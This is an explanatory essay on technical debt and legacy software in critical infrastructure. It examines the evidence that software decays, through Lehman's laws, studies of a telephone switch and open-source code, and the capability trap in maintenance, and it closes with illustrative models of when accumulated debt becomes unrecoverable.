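# Technical debt, legacy software and the slow failure of critical infrastructure

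## What the scenario claims

Electricity grids, payment networks, railways and government offices run on software, some of it decades old. Programmers have patched that software many times, and in some places nobody still working there knows everything it does. Some programmers and writers have worried that this could get steadily worse until people lose, perhaps for good, the ability to repair the systems they depend on or change what those systems do. This would happen gradually over many years, without needing an attack or a single disaster, as each change became a little harder than the last and more of the people who understood the systems retired.

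In this scenario, control is the ability of the people responsible for a system to change what it does, on purpose and in time. A loss of control is unrecoverable if no available effort could reverse it, which is a much stronger condition than being slow or expensive to reverse.

In 2015, a Commodore Amiga, a home computer from the 1980s, still ran the heating and air conditioning of 19 public schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan. Digital Trends' *There's a 30-year-old Commodore Amiga still controlling heat and AC* reported that it switched boilers, fans and pumps by radio, on a frequency that interfered with the maintenance crew's walkie-talkies, so the crew sometimes had to stop using them for 15 minutes. A high school student had written the program. Engadget's *An '80s-era Amiga controls the heating for an entire school district* (2015) reported that when something went wrong, the district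 had to contact him, by then middle-aged, and hope he could fix it. A new system would have cost up to $2 million. Raw Story's *Cash-strapped Michigan school system uses 1980s home computer to control heating* reported that officials hoped to pay for one from a $175 million bond, which the community approved in 2015, according to School News Network (2018).

The Amiga was a curiosity and never much of a danger, because staff could set the climate in each building by hand if the computer died, and the district could buy a replacement from somebody else. The scenario is about systems that people can no longer run by hand or replace.

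### Debt, interest and legacy systems

Technical debt is the usual name for the shortcuts and outdated choices that build up in such systems and make later changes cost more. The metaphor comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who worked on a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities. Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development, he wrote, if the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. Until they do, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest". Too much unrevised code makes a program "unmasterable". Programmers then specialise narrowly, the product becomes inflexible, and the debt can eventually halt a whole engineering organisation.

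In *Technical Debt*, the software developer Martin Fowler (2019) illustrates the idea with a numerical example. A new feature takes four days to add to a program with a clear structure and six days to add to a muddled one. The two extra days are the interest, and the five days needed to clean up the structure are the principal. Cleaning up first makes no sense for a single feature, because the job would take nine days instead of six. For three features, it saves one day, taking seventeen days instead of eighteen. Cleaning up first saves time once the number of future changes, multiplied by the interest on each, exceeds the principal.

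Fowler added that teams can estimate these quantities only roughly, and that the metaphor fails at one point. A bank charges interest as time passes, but bad code makes extra work only when somebody has to change it, so programmers can leave dreadful but stable code alone. That is more or less what the Grand Rapids district did, and much of the scenario depends on how long such a policy can last.

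In Cunningham's metaphor, the debt is the gap between a program and what its programmers have since learned about the problem it solves. He explained this in a 2009 video, transcribed as *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, in which he rejected many readers' view that the metaphor permits writing sloppy code now and tidying it later. He said that if programmers keep adding features and never reorganise the code to match what they have learned, every job takes longer, until "the interest is total" and they make no progress. Cunningham was speaking from experience and offered no measurements. But the scenario depends on such a limit, and his is an early description of one.

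A legacy system is one still in use although its technology is outdated or the people who knew it are gone. Older British government guidance, *Commercial and supplier management approach to mitigating and preventing legacy IT*, listed five signs of legacy technology, including that the supplier no longer supports it and that nobody can update it. In August 2026 the government replaced the definitions in its risk framework. Under the *Updated Definition of Legacy IT* (2026), a system counts as legacy, whatever its age, if it crosses a threshold of unacceptable burden or risk on any one of seven criteria. One criterion is a shortage of people with the skills and knowledge to maintain the system. Another is reliance on something that is itself legacy, so legacy status can spread along a chain of dependent systems.

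Maintenance means correcting a system's errors, adapting it to changed surroundings and adding functions after its first release, so that it stays useful. Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power, water, payments and transport, whose prolonged failure would endanger life or basic economic activity.

### Why untouched software stops working

Fowler's exception would excuse much old code from maintenance if the world stood still. In *Software Aging*, David Parnas (1994) imagined a computer scientist objecting that a program is a mathematical product and mathematics does not decay. He thought this true but not really relevant, and argued that software ages in two distinct ways. The first is "lack of movement". A program he had built in 1960 would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would use it because users had come to expect more.

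Parnas called the second way of ageing "ignorant surgery". People who do not know the original design make changes that contradict it, and maintainers then have to know both the design rules and the exceptions to them. After many such changes, the original designers no longer understand the program, and neither do the people who changed it. This leaves owners with an awkward choice, because changing the software remedies the first kind of ageing but can cause the second.

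Software can also fail because the software it depends on changes. Konrad Hinsen, a French biophysicist, dislikes the phrase "software rot" because it blames the wrong part. In *Sustainable software and reproducible research*, Hinsen (2017) described scientific software as having four layers. Scripts for individual projects depend on the tools of their discipline, which depend on general scientific libraries, and all of these depend on operating systems and compilers (the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run). A change in any lower layer can break the layers above it, much as an earthquake can bring down a sound house. The computer scientist John Regehr has listed some of the ways this happens. An update that fixes a bug in a library can break an application that relied on the old behaviour, and an improved compiler can expose a timing error that had been harmless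 for years. When attackers discover a new class of attack, previously harmless inputs become dangerous.

Software can fail simply because a date has passed. The British mobile network O2 lost its data services at 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, in an outage that lasted nearly 24 hours and affected 25 million customers. Ofcom's *Decision to conclude investigation O2 network outage* traced the fault to software from the supplier Ericsson. *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (Daffron and Quantrill, 2018) explained that a digital certificate in that software had expired. Machines use these certificates to prove their identity to one another, and each certificate has an end date.

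Expiry can also weaken a computer's security without its owner noticing. The certificates behind Secure Boot, a feature that checks that a computer starts with trusted software, date from 2011 and began to expire in June 2026. A Windows machine without the new ones still starts and operates normally, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). But it loses protection against new threats, which Windows Central's *Microsoft just issued a Secure Boot warning for 2026* (2026) described as a "degraded security state".

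However, the pace of change in the software that programs depend on is partly a matter of choice. Hinsen compared software developers to house owners in an earthquake zone, who can treat the house as disposable, repair it after every tremor, build it to withstand shaking, or find stable ground. Most developers choose one of the first two. Hinsen knew of no proven technique for the third. The fourth is possible, and he gave the example of banks, which have kept programs in the old language COBOL running for decades. The need for constant change therefore comes partly from how the software industry works, including planned obsolescence and security fixes, and an operator who pays for stability can avoid some of it.

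### The argument in seven premises

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Critical infrastructure depends on software that must keep changing.
2. Change makes software harder to change, unless somebody spends work against the effect.
3. Organisations underfund that work, and past some point they cannot catch up.
4. Understanding of the software leaves with the people who have it, and their successors cannot fully rebuild it.
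5. Machine-written code widens the gap between what systems do and what people understand of them.
6. The decline becomes general instead of staying local.
7. No available effort can reverse it.

Several of these premises combine two claims, and the second is usually harder to establish. Premise 2 includes an exception, as did the law that the computer scientist Meir Lehman formulated in 1980. The encyclopedia article *Technical debt* quotes him as writing that complexity increases "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". Premise 3 combines an ordinary complaint about budgets with a claim about a point of no return. In premise 4, it is hardly controversial that people leave, but it is contested whether a newcomer with the code and the documents can recover what they knew. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur doubted it. Premise 6 needs an explanation of how small, slow declines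 could add up to a large and perhaps rapid failure.

The first three premises are enough for costly stagnation. Fowler's figures, extended a little, illustrate how. A team with 240 working days a year can make 60 changes if each takes four days, 40 if each takes six, and six if each takes 40. Suppose new laws, expiring certificates and withdrawn products force ten changes a year. The team can keep up as long as a change takes no more than 24 days. Beyond that, it falls further behind every year and has lost control of the system in the sense defined above, even if the system still runs and its users are content.

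Stagnation of this sort is expensive and sometimes dangerous, but the owner can replace the old system, as Parnas noted that owners of badly aged products often had to do. Permanent loss requires replacement to fail as well, which the later premises are meant to establish. Premise 4 would make replacement much harder, because whoever builds the new system has to find out what the old one does, including the parts nobody wrote down. A single struggling operator could still seek help from healthy suppliers, trained programmers or a neighbouring utility that had solved the same problem, but under premise 6 that help would not be available. Thirty years of determined effort might reverse even a general decline, so the argument also needs premise 7, which the first six premises do not entail.

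Premise 5 affects how fast and how widely the gap opens. The argument for permanent loss works without it if understanding is gradually lost for other reasons, and adding it to the first three premises does not show that stagnation would be permanent.

Evidence for the scenario is therefore easy to overcount. Outages, failed replacement projects and an ageing workforce support the early premises, but even decades of such examples could provide little evidence for or against the seventh. A person can also find every step plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely. As an illustration, if premises 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before, the chance that all six hold would be about 26 per cent.

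### Two early statements

Most of the argument predates the computer. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), later collected in *The eternal moment, and other stories*, describes humanity living in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, light, music and conversation. The engineers who designed it are long dead. They left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion of them, but nobody "understood the monster as a whole". Early in the decline, the inhabitants give up the respirators they need to go to the surface, and hardly anyone objects.

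The failures start small, with odd noises in the music, then mouldy artificial fruit, then bath water that stinks. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises repairs that never come, and after a while they stop minding. When the beds fail to appear, the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. The decline is therefore more than neglect, because the means of repair is part of the decaying system and the ability to fix things declines along with the things. The end comes suddenly, when the communication system breaks down all over the world. Nothing can be done for the people in the cells, but humanity does not quite end, since one character insists that others are living on the surface, outside the Machine. Forster's version of premise 7 therefore rests on universal dependence and the discarded respirators as much as on the broken machinery.

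The other statement is *Preventing the collapse of civilization*, a talk that the American game designer and programmer Jonathan Blow gave at a developers' conference in Moscow in May 2019. Blow argued that software was already in decline and that few people noticed because it was "free riding on hardware", meaning that faster machines hid how much worse the programs had become. He said that a slow collapse is hard to see from inside, and that the Bronze Age civilisations took about a hundred years to collapse. He worried most about the loss of knowledge between generations. He quoted the chip designer Bob Colwell, who once asked Texas Instruments why so many chips across the industry had become unreliable. The answer was that experienced engineers had designed the first generation and new graduates the next, and the graduates did not know to ask how a change of packaging would affect electrical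 spikes.

Blow's evidence for a decline is thin. He collected screenshots of bugs over a couple of days but had no similar collection from 1990 for comparison. He judged programmers' productivity by how little Facebook and Twitter seemed to change from year to year, which leaves out any work users don't see. Some of his own examples also suggest that lost knowledge can be recovered. The man at Texas Instruments could say exactly what had gone wrong, and around 1990 researchers worked out how the Romans had made a glass cup that changes colour with the light.

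He was more persuasive about game engines, the large shared programs on which studios build their games. The companies behind Unity and Unreal, two widely used engines, hired people who had learned the craft at studios that wrote their own. As more studios rent an engine instead, fewer people learn to write one. Eventually nobody can build a competitor, and later, perhaps, nobody can properly maintain the engines that everyone uses. This is a concrete way premise 6 could come about. Renting a shared engine is sensible for each studio, but as more studios do it, they eliminate the work that taught people how to repair or replace one. Blow did not go as far as premise 7. He thought software had become so needlessly complicated that improvements were easy to find, and that simplifying it "only requires the will to do it".

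## Does software become harder to change with age?

Researchers have been gathering better evidence than Blow's screenshots since 1969. That year Meir Lehman, whose law supplied the exception in premise 2, studied how programmers worked at IBM, hoping to make them more effective. IBM took little notice, but the study started a field of research, according to *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013). In a 1974 lecture at Imperial College London, Lehman presented three "laws" of how programs change over the years. He kept rewording them and adding more, and the last version, from 1996, has eight.

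### Lehman's laws and their conditions

Lehman at first applied the laws only to large programs, but two programs of similar size could behave quite differently, so around 1980 he began to sort programs by their relation to the world instead. An S-type program solves a completely specified problem. It is either correct or incorrect, and once it is correct the work is over. A P-type program addresses a problem that people can state exactly but solve only approximately, such as playing chess, so there is always a better approximation to try.

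Lehman described E-type programs as those that "mechanize a human or societal activity", a phrase that *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020) quotes from his 1980 paper of the same name. Such a program becomes part of the world it models. A payment system, for example, lets people pay in new ways, which changes their habits and creates new demands on the system. Much of the software in critical infrastructure is E-type, and from 1980 onward Lehman intended his laws to cover only this type.

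Three of the eight laws bear on premises 1 and 2. Under the law of continuing change, an E-type system becomes progressively less satisfactory to use unless people continually adapt it. The law of increasing complexity is essentially premise 2, including its "unless" clause. Under the law of declining quality, a system's quality will appear to decline unless its owners rigorously adapt it to changes in its surroundings. This law covers what Parnas called "lack of movement", in which quality appears to decline although the program itself stays the same.

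The "unless" clauses make the second and third of these laws conditional tendencies. They describe what happens to a system that nobody works to keep in order, and they predict little about a particular railway or bank unless we know how much of that work its programmers do. Murray Woodside built this condition into an early mathematical model of the laws, published in 1980, which balanced "progressive" work, which adds features, against "antiregressive" work, which keeps a program well structured and documented.

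The same clauses make the laws hard to refute. If a program's complexity stays level for ten years, the law may be false, or the maintainers may have done enough work to stop complexity from rising. A fair test would have to measure both that work and the complexity, and few studies have done so. Lehman's initial evidence was also narrow, since the 1974 laws rested on one product, IBM's operating system OS/360, and on the figures the company had let him see.

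### Fifteen years of changes to a telephone switch

*Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) used much better data, the entire record of changes to the software of a telephone switching system. The system was fifteen years old and had about 100 million lines of source code in some 5,000 modules (here, directories of related files). More than 10,000 developers had worked on it. The researchers found that these developers almost unanimously felt the code was getting worse, and set out to check whether they were right.

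"Does Code Decay?" defines code as decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. Most later writers start from this definition. The paper acknowledges that "should be" is elusive. Some code is hard to change because its job is hard, and the changes people ask for can become more ambitious. Decayed code can still be correct, and it can even gain value as it decays, since the changes that damage its structure are often the ones that users wanted.

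Nobody can observe decay directly under this definition, so the researchers devised indices, which they likened to medical tests. Some were simple measures from the database, such as the number of files a change touched, the number of changes to a module in a given period, and the average age of its lines. Others combined these measures to predict faults or working hours. The researchers applied the indices to one subsystem of about 100 modules and 2,500 files, which developers had edited roughly 130,000 times.

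The first measure was the span of a change, meaning the number of files it touched. Wide changes are harder because a developer has to learn about unfamiliar files from colleagues and is more likely to disturb the connections between parts. In 1989 fewer than 2 per cent of changes touched more than one file, and by 1996 more than 5 per cent did. The increase was statistically significant, although about nineteen changes in twenty still touched only one file.

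The next index concerned modularity, the separation of a program into parts that people can change independently. The researchers drew a map that placed modules close together if developers had often changed them together. The 1988 map had two distinct clusters, of 11 and 26 modules. The distance between the clusters, divided by a measure of their internal spread, was 6.43 in 1988, 3.77 in 1989 and 3.56 in 1996, when the two clusters were no longer distinguishable by eye.

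Nearly all of the measured fall came in one year, which looks more like the effect of some particular new requirement than steady wear. The authors suspected that unanticipated functions had helped to break down the separation. As an example of how this can happen, they noted that the designers of switching systems had assumed that a telephone stays in one place. Supporting mobile telephones required changes that cut across the original design.

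Faults told a more complicated story. The best model estimated a module's potential for future faults by adding up a contribution from each past change:

fault potential ∝ Σ e^(−0.75 × age of the change in years) × log(lines added + lines deleted)

Large changes add more to a module's predicted faults than small ones, and a change counts for about half as much after one year and about a tenth as much after three. Once the model included the size and date of changes, a module's length, its complexity and the number of developers who had worked on it did not improve the prediction. The result shows that changing code introduces faults, but not that the hundredth change introduces more of them than the tenth, which is what decay would mean. The model also did not distinguish more decayed modules from less decayed ones, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

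The last analysis examined effort, which the database recorded in working hours only for whole features, such as call waiting. Only 54 features had usable figures. Features that touched more files took more effort, and the increase was steeper for very wide changes. But the equation accounted for only 38 per cent of the variation in effort. One of its terms also implied that features needing more edits took less work, which the authors found puzzling and traced to about five features.

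"Does Code Decay?" calls the evidence "mixed, but on the whole persuasive", which seems fair. The developers' impressions, the wider changes and the loss of modularity all pointed the same way, and the analysis of effort suggested that wider changes took more work. But some of the widening could simply reflect the subsystem's growth, and the sample of effort data was small. The paper also reports no dramatic or widespread decay, which it describes as unsurprising because the product was successful and people were still adding features. A system that had decayed beyond use would probably not have supplied fifteen years of records. The paper mentions anecdotes about systems that nobody could change any further, but leaves open whether decay is ever fatal.

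The study did not compare the hours that similar changes took in the system's early and late years. It found that changes became wider and that wider changes took more effort, so the rise in effort over time is an inference. In the earlier extension of Fowler's example, the team lost control only when a change took more than six times as long as it did at the start. Nothing in the record of the telephone switch suggests an increase on that scale.

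### Tests on open-source software

Because open-source projects publish their code and its history, researchers could test the laws on many more programs. In *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011) examined 705 releases of nine C programs with a combined history of 108 years. Several of these programs are themselves infrastructure. BIND, for instance, is the leading server for the internet's domain name system, and Sendmail passes email between machines.

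Only the laws of continuing change and continuing growth held for all nine programs. Samba, which lets Windows and Unix machines work together, grew from about 5,500 lines to more than a million in fifteen years. The results for complexity depended on how the researchers measured it. They counted the decision points in the code and the cases in which modules shared variables. Both totals rose in every program, which is almost inevitable when a program grows. When the researchers adjusted for size, the first measure rose in three programs and the second in only one.

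The adjusted figure may be misleading, because the researchers divided the totals by the number of possible pairs of modules, which grows roughly with the square of the number of modules. OpenSSH, a program for secure connections, went from 34 modules to 106, so its possible pairs increased from 561 to 5,565. With growth like that, a program could become much harder to understand while its adjusted figure fell. The unadjusted figure has the opposite fault, because it counts all growth as deterioration.

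Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou (2015), in *Studying the evolution of PHP web applications*, reached similar conclusions from 30 projects written in PHP, a language for websites. Their sample included WordPress and Drupal, which many organisations use to run their sites. The projects continued to change and grow, as the laws predicted. The number of decision points per line of code rose significantly in six projects, fell in twelve and showed no clear trend in the rest. The evidence on quality was inconclusive. For example, a composite index of maintainability improved in 15 of the 23 projects where it had a trend, but classes (the units that make up such code) came to depend on more of the other classes in 12 of 16.

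This is evidence against an unconditional law of increasing complexity, though weaker than the count suggests. Measuring decisions per line has a drawback similar to the one in the C study, because a project can lower its score by adding simple code. Herraiz and colleagues report another study in which the average complexity of Linux fell partly because developers kept adding small functions. The PHP sample was also favourable, because developers had recommended its large projects, partly for signs of high quality. The PHP researchers guessed that reliable shared libraries had helped to keep the applications simple. If so, some of the complexity may have moved into the libraries, where somebody else has to maintain it.

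The law of continuing change passed every test, but programs almost had to be changing to be included in the studies. Neamtiu and colleagues chose programs that people were actively maintaining, and Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou required at least five releases. These studies show that people keep changing the software they maintain. They cannot show that software becomes useless if people leave it alone, because they included no software that had been left alone. The expiring certificates, withdrawn products and changing foundations described earlier support that half of premise 1, but this evidence consists mostly of individual cases.

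Neamtiu and colleagues looked for the "work" that Lehman's condition requires and found that programmers rarely made changes to reduce complexity. Simplification usually came as a by-product of large redesigns. BIND, for example, shrank from 254,000 lines to 206,000 between two versions when its developers rewrote two components. This evidence suggests that a project can avoid much routine tidying if it undergoes a major reconstruction now and then, but many operators of old systems have put off such reconstruction.

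Who develops the software may also matter. In a 1988 doctoral thesis, summarised by Herraiz and colleagues, Pirzada compared three lines of the Unix operating system. The research and academic versions kept growing quickly. Only the commercial version slowed as Lehman expected from rising complexity, and Pirzada blamed commercial pressure for the deterioration. The comparison covered only one family of products in the 1980s, but the owners of power stations and payment networks mostly buy or commission software under commercial pressure, so the result may fit them better than results from volunteer projects.

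By 2013, most of the open-source tests reviewed by Herraiz and colleagues had rejected the law of increasing complexity, and the reviewers concluded that further changes did not seem to get harder. This conclusion is too strong, because many of the studies inferred it from how fast programs grew, and an open-source project can grow faster simply because more people join. If each change takes more work, a bank with a fixed team and budget cannot compensate by adding people.

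### Why untouched code can become more reliable

The strongest evidence that software does not simply get worse with age comes from the same telephone switch. *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (Graves, Karr and colleagues, 2000) used only information available by the end of March 1994 to predict the next two years' faults in 80 modules of one subsystem, about 1.5 million lines of code. Those years brought more than 1,500 fault reports, with over a hundred in each of four modules and none in eighteen. Modules whose code was on average a year older had roughly a third fewer faults than otherwise similar modules.

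An obvious explanation for why older code has fewer faults is that programmers fix the faults users run into, so fewer remain as long as nobody adds new ones. However, selection could produce the same pattern. Programmers have to rewrite code that keeps failing, which resets its recorded age, so the code that stays old is disproportionately code that worked from the start. The figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, operators have good reason to expect fewer surprises from a module that has run unchanged for years than from its replacement, provided that its surroundings stay the same.

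Security is a harder test, because attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never supply. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) followed the operating system OpenBSD through fifteen versions over seven and a half years and found strong statistical evidence that its security improved with age. By the end, 61 per cent of the lines of code had remained unchanged since before the first version in the study. The original code also accounted for 62 per cent of the reported vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker could exploit. Line for line, old code was therefore not markedly safer over the whole period, but security improved in that people discovered vulnerabilities less often as time went on.

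A later study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the record to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of the web browser Firefox. It found that both became more secure with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. This suggests that the improvement comes from years of finding and fixing flaws, and that replacing old code could undo some of it.

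Other researchers have found no such trend. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods, which would mean that finding and patching them had done little to improve it. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reported no significant rise or fall in security bugs across projects as a whole, though individual projects could show a strong trend in either direction. Many people have looked for flaws in OpenBSD and Firefox and fixed them. If very few people have done the same for a water company's control software, its age alone is little reason to think it secure.

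All these studies count reported flaws, so their results depend on how hard people looked as well as on how many flaws exist. Ozment and Schechter found at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines in the code that each new version of OpenBSD introduced, and they expected the figures to rise as more were found. A flaw can go unnoticed for decades because nobody has tried the input that triggers it. AI models now do some of the searching, and if a model reads old code more thoroughly or more cheaply than human reviewers did, the number of known flaws can jump within weeks without any change to the program.

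Such a jump would weaken the case for trusting old code and turn a question about reliability into one about maintenance. The owner of a stable program can usually leave an unknown flaw alone, but once attackers know of it, somebody has to repair or shield the program, and may have to do so quickly in code nobody has opened for years.

### What this means for infrastructure

A system can become harder to change even as it becomes less likely to fail. A new web application may be easy to change but still break every week. A thirty-year-old program that settles payments may run for years without an error, even though the bank would need months to add a field to it. The studies of old code are about the chance of failure, whereas control depends on how hard the code is to change. Evidence that untouched code becomes more reliable is therefore compatible with premise 2. It may also help explain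 why owners neglect the problem, since each year without a failure gives them another reason to leave the system as it is.

Outage records are therefore a poor guide to whether an operator still has control. A better guide would be how long a routine change takes, how many parts of the system it touches and how often it causes a new fault, compared with the same figures five years earlier. If an operator has made no changes in that time, its record is almost useless as a guide. A new law or the withdrawal of a product will probably force its next change, which is likely to be large. In the telephone switch, large, recent changes were the best predictor of faults.

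Changes to software can themselves cause faults. Graves and colleagues describe a limit at which each change causes, on average, one further fault, and the system becomes unmanageable. Suppose that every change introduces r faults on average, and that fixing each fault takes another change with the same risk. One intended change then requires a total of 1 + r + r² + … changes, which equals 1/(1 − r) as long as r is below 1. The total is 1.25 changes when r is 0.2, 2 when r is 0.5, and 10 when r is 0.9. When r reaches 1, the repairs never end. A team's fault rate could therefore rise for years with little effect on its workload before the workload began to multiply. Neither study of the switch reported that the system was near this limit.

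Owners can avoid much of the danger by changing less of their code. Lehman thought that programmers could always divide an E-type program until every piece was simple enough to specify completely, and such a piece may never need to change. The nine C programs give this some support, since most changes were to a small fraction of the code and programmers altered the connections between functions far less often than the code inside them. A power company could in principle freeze the calculation that trips a circuit breaker and confine its changes to billing and reporting.

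But this works only while the boundary between the frozen parts and the changing ones lasts, and in the telephone switch such a boundary largely broke down within a year. Premise 1 is therefore safest as a claim about whole systems, since many of their parts can go unchanged for decades. Premise 2 is plausible in its conditional form. One large commercial system provides good evidence for it, but the evidence from open-source projects is conflicting. No study here establishes how fast the cost of a change rises when nobody does the work that Lehman's law requires, so the danger to a particular grid or payment network depends heavily on whether its owner pays for that work.

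## When repair can no longer keep up

Neglect makes every later change cost more, so owners have an obvious reason to pay for the work that Lehman's law requires. According to premise 3, many will underpay anyway and eventually be unable to catch up. The fullest explanation of how this happens comes from factories. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, the management researchers Repenning and Sterman (2001) asked why so many companies got little from adopting proven ways of improving their work. After more than a dozen case studies, in industries from oil to telecommunications, they blamed a loop they called the capability trap, in which pressure for output leads companies to cut maintenance, which lowers capacity and raises the pressure.

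### How the trap closes

A factory's output depends on how many hours people work and how much each hour produces, which Repenning and Sterman call capability. A manager who needs more output can try to raise either. Working harder, through overtime and closer supervision, raises output at once, but only for as long as the effort lasts. Improving the process, by maintaining machines, training people and removing the causes of defects, raises the output of every later hour. But the benefit takes months to arrive in a simple process and can take years in a complex one, and the hours spent on improvement are lost to production.

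When people can't work any more overtime, they find time by skipping maintenance, training and documentation. Capability does not fall straight away, because machines serviced last month keep running. During this "grace period", output rises while spending on maintenance falls, so neglect looks like good management. A software engineer who skips documentation to meet a deadline gets the same early benefit, but has a harder time fixing bugs when she returns to the code weeks or months later.

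Then breakdowns increase. Output drops below the target again, and repairs take up hours that used to go into prevention, so people skip even more maintenance and cause more breakdowns. The loop can also run the other way, since fewer breakdowns leave more time for prevention. Repenning and Sterman rarely saw this happen, partly because firms tended to use the first gains to cut staff or raise targets.

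Managers often miss the trap because the evidence is misleading. Suppose a manager pressures each worker for six more productive hours a week. The workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by quietly dropping training and maintenance. The manager sees all six, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure on effort by a factor of three. When output falls a year later, more pressure seems the obvious remedy. Firms also promote people who rescue failing projects, and those people then favour others like themselves.

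### Two companies that got out

By 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont was spending 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants were running 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. A plant has to repair critical equipment that breaks, so managers who must save money cut planned maintenance instead, and the breakdowns that follow cost more than the cuts saved. A team at Du Pont built a computer model of this process and turned it into a game for the staff. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent at the plants that had adopted the new programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7 per cent at 23 comparable plants that had not.

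BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same programme in 1994, after cost cutting in the 1980s had led to more breakdowns and less planned maintenance. Maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months. Later the average time between pump failures increased from 12 months to 58 months. BP had meanwhile announced that it would close the refinery, but in 1998 another company bought it for $215 million and kept it open.

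Neither case was an experiment. The Du Pont plants that took up the programme may have had keener managers, and the Lima figures come largely from conference presentations about the programme, with no similar refinery for comparison. Still, both cases count against a strict reading of premise 3, because two organisations deep in the trap escaped it. They had to accept higher costs first, which an organisation without reserves may be unable to do. They also still had people who knew how to do the repairs, and finding time for repairs will not be enough if those people have left. One Lima team stopped wasteful butane flaring in two weeks, for $5,000, after knowing how to do it for eight years.

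### Software firms and public services

Organizations can fall into this trap even when competition is weak and the remedy is simple. Lyneis and Sterman, in *Green, Simple, and Profitable*, studied building maintenance at a large American research university that could afford long-term investments. Its mechanics knew that it pays to fix equipment before it breaks, yet nearly all their work was emergencies and customer requests. The pressure came from university leaders, who cut the maintenance budget and, when the department coped, were encouraged to cut it further. Public utilities and government offices may make the same mistake, since they too can face little competition and still have tight budgets.

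For software, the closest evidence comes from two products of one large technology company. Rahmandad's *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development* compares them using about 70 interviews and internal records. Both teams followed the same general process and shared some locations. One product, Alpha, had led its market before running into long delays and poor quality. Its developers were spending 30 to 50 per cent of their effort on urgent fixes for individual customers, while the figure for the other product, Beta, stayed below 10 per cent.

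Rahmandad explained how competent managers could end up overloading their teams. A manager raises the workload a little, sees more features come out, and raises it again. But the extra defects reach customers only after the release, and their complaints take months more to reach the developers. By then the manager has settled on a workload that the team can sustain only if it never has to fix those defects. *Capability Erosion Dynamics* (Rahmandad and Repenning, 2016) calls this the "adaptation trap". Over a longer period, old defects also cause mistakes in new code that depends on the defective code, and Rahmandad thought that rescuing a product at that stage might often be infeasible. However, the study covers only two products from one company and includes no example of a team that tried and failed.

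*The Capability Trap*, by Landry and Sterman, extended the idea to public infrastructure. A federal review in 2015 found that the Washington Metro had missed or fallen behind on inspections and preventive maintenance, and that its contractors sometimes had to redo their work. The following year, after an electrical fire, the general manager closed the entire system for 29 hours and then tried to fit three years of maintenance into about one, closing parts of the track for weeks. Landry and Sterman wrote before the outcome of this effort was clear. American governments spent $20.4 billion between 2009 and 2011 on new roads that added 1 per cent to the network, and $16.5 billion on repairing the other 99 per cent. The share of roads in good condition fell from 41 per cent in 2008 to 37 per cent.

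Landry and Sterman offered these cases to encourage research, not as proof. They also warned that other loops can look similar. When a transport system loses passengers, for example, each remaining ticket has to cover more of its fixed costs, and higher fares can drive more passengers away even if maintenance is excellent. Unlike rails, code does not wear out with use, so the trap carries over to software only where owners have to keep changing it, which they do under premise 1.

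### The tipping point in numbers

A team that falls behind gradually may not be able to catch up gradually. *Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) shows this in a simulation of a company that launches a new product every year. Its engineers can skip early planning for next year's product to fix problems in this year's, but they then have more problems to fix next year. If they complete 60 per cent of the planning in one year, they manage about 75 per cent the next and nearly all of it the year after, but if they complete only 40 per cent, they manage about 25 per cent the next year and eventually none. The company recovers from a single year with 20 per cent more work, but not from one with 25 per cent more, even though the workload then returns to normal.

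A simpler example shows where such a threshold comes from. The figures are an illustration and describe no real system. A team has a yearly capacity of 100 units of effort and must make 60 changes a year, each of which takes one unit. Every unit of technical debt, D, costs the team 0.1 units of capacity a year. Each change adds 0.2 units of debt, and the team spends all its spare effort on repair, which retires debt one for one. In a year, then:

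- the spare effort is 100 − 0.1D − 60, or 40 − 0.1D
- the changes add 60 × 0.2 = 12 units of debt
- next year's debt is D + 12 − (40 − 0.1D), or 1.1D − 28

The tipping point is a debt of 280, where D equals 1.1D − 28 and debt stays level. A debt of 200 falls to 192 the next year, then falls more and more quickly until the team clears it in the fourteenth year. A debt of 300 rises to 302 the next year.

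The team with 300 units of debt would look healthy to an inspector. It makes all 60 changes and still has 10 units of effort for repair, but its changes add 12 units of debt while its repairs remove 10. The debt takes nineteen years to pass 400.

When the debt reaches 400, required changes take up the team's entire remaining capacity of 60, leaving no spare effort for repair. The next year the debt is 412 and the capacity 58.8, so the team can no longer make every required change and has begun to lose control of the system. The formula above no longer applies because there is no spare effort to subtract. Capacity now shrinks by 2 per cent a year, since every change the team makes adds debt. Ten years after the debt reached 400, the team can make 49 changes a year and has left about 62 undone, roughly a year's worth.

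The tipping point depends heavily on how much work the team must do and on how productive its repairs are:

| Required changes a year | Debt retired per unit of repair effort | Next year's debt | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1.1D − 28 | 280 |
| 80 | 1 | 1.1D − 4 | 40 |
| 60 | 2 | 1.2D − 68 | 340 |

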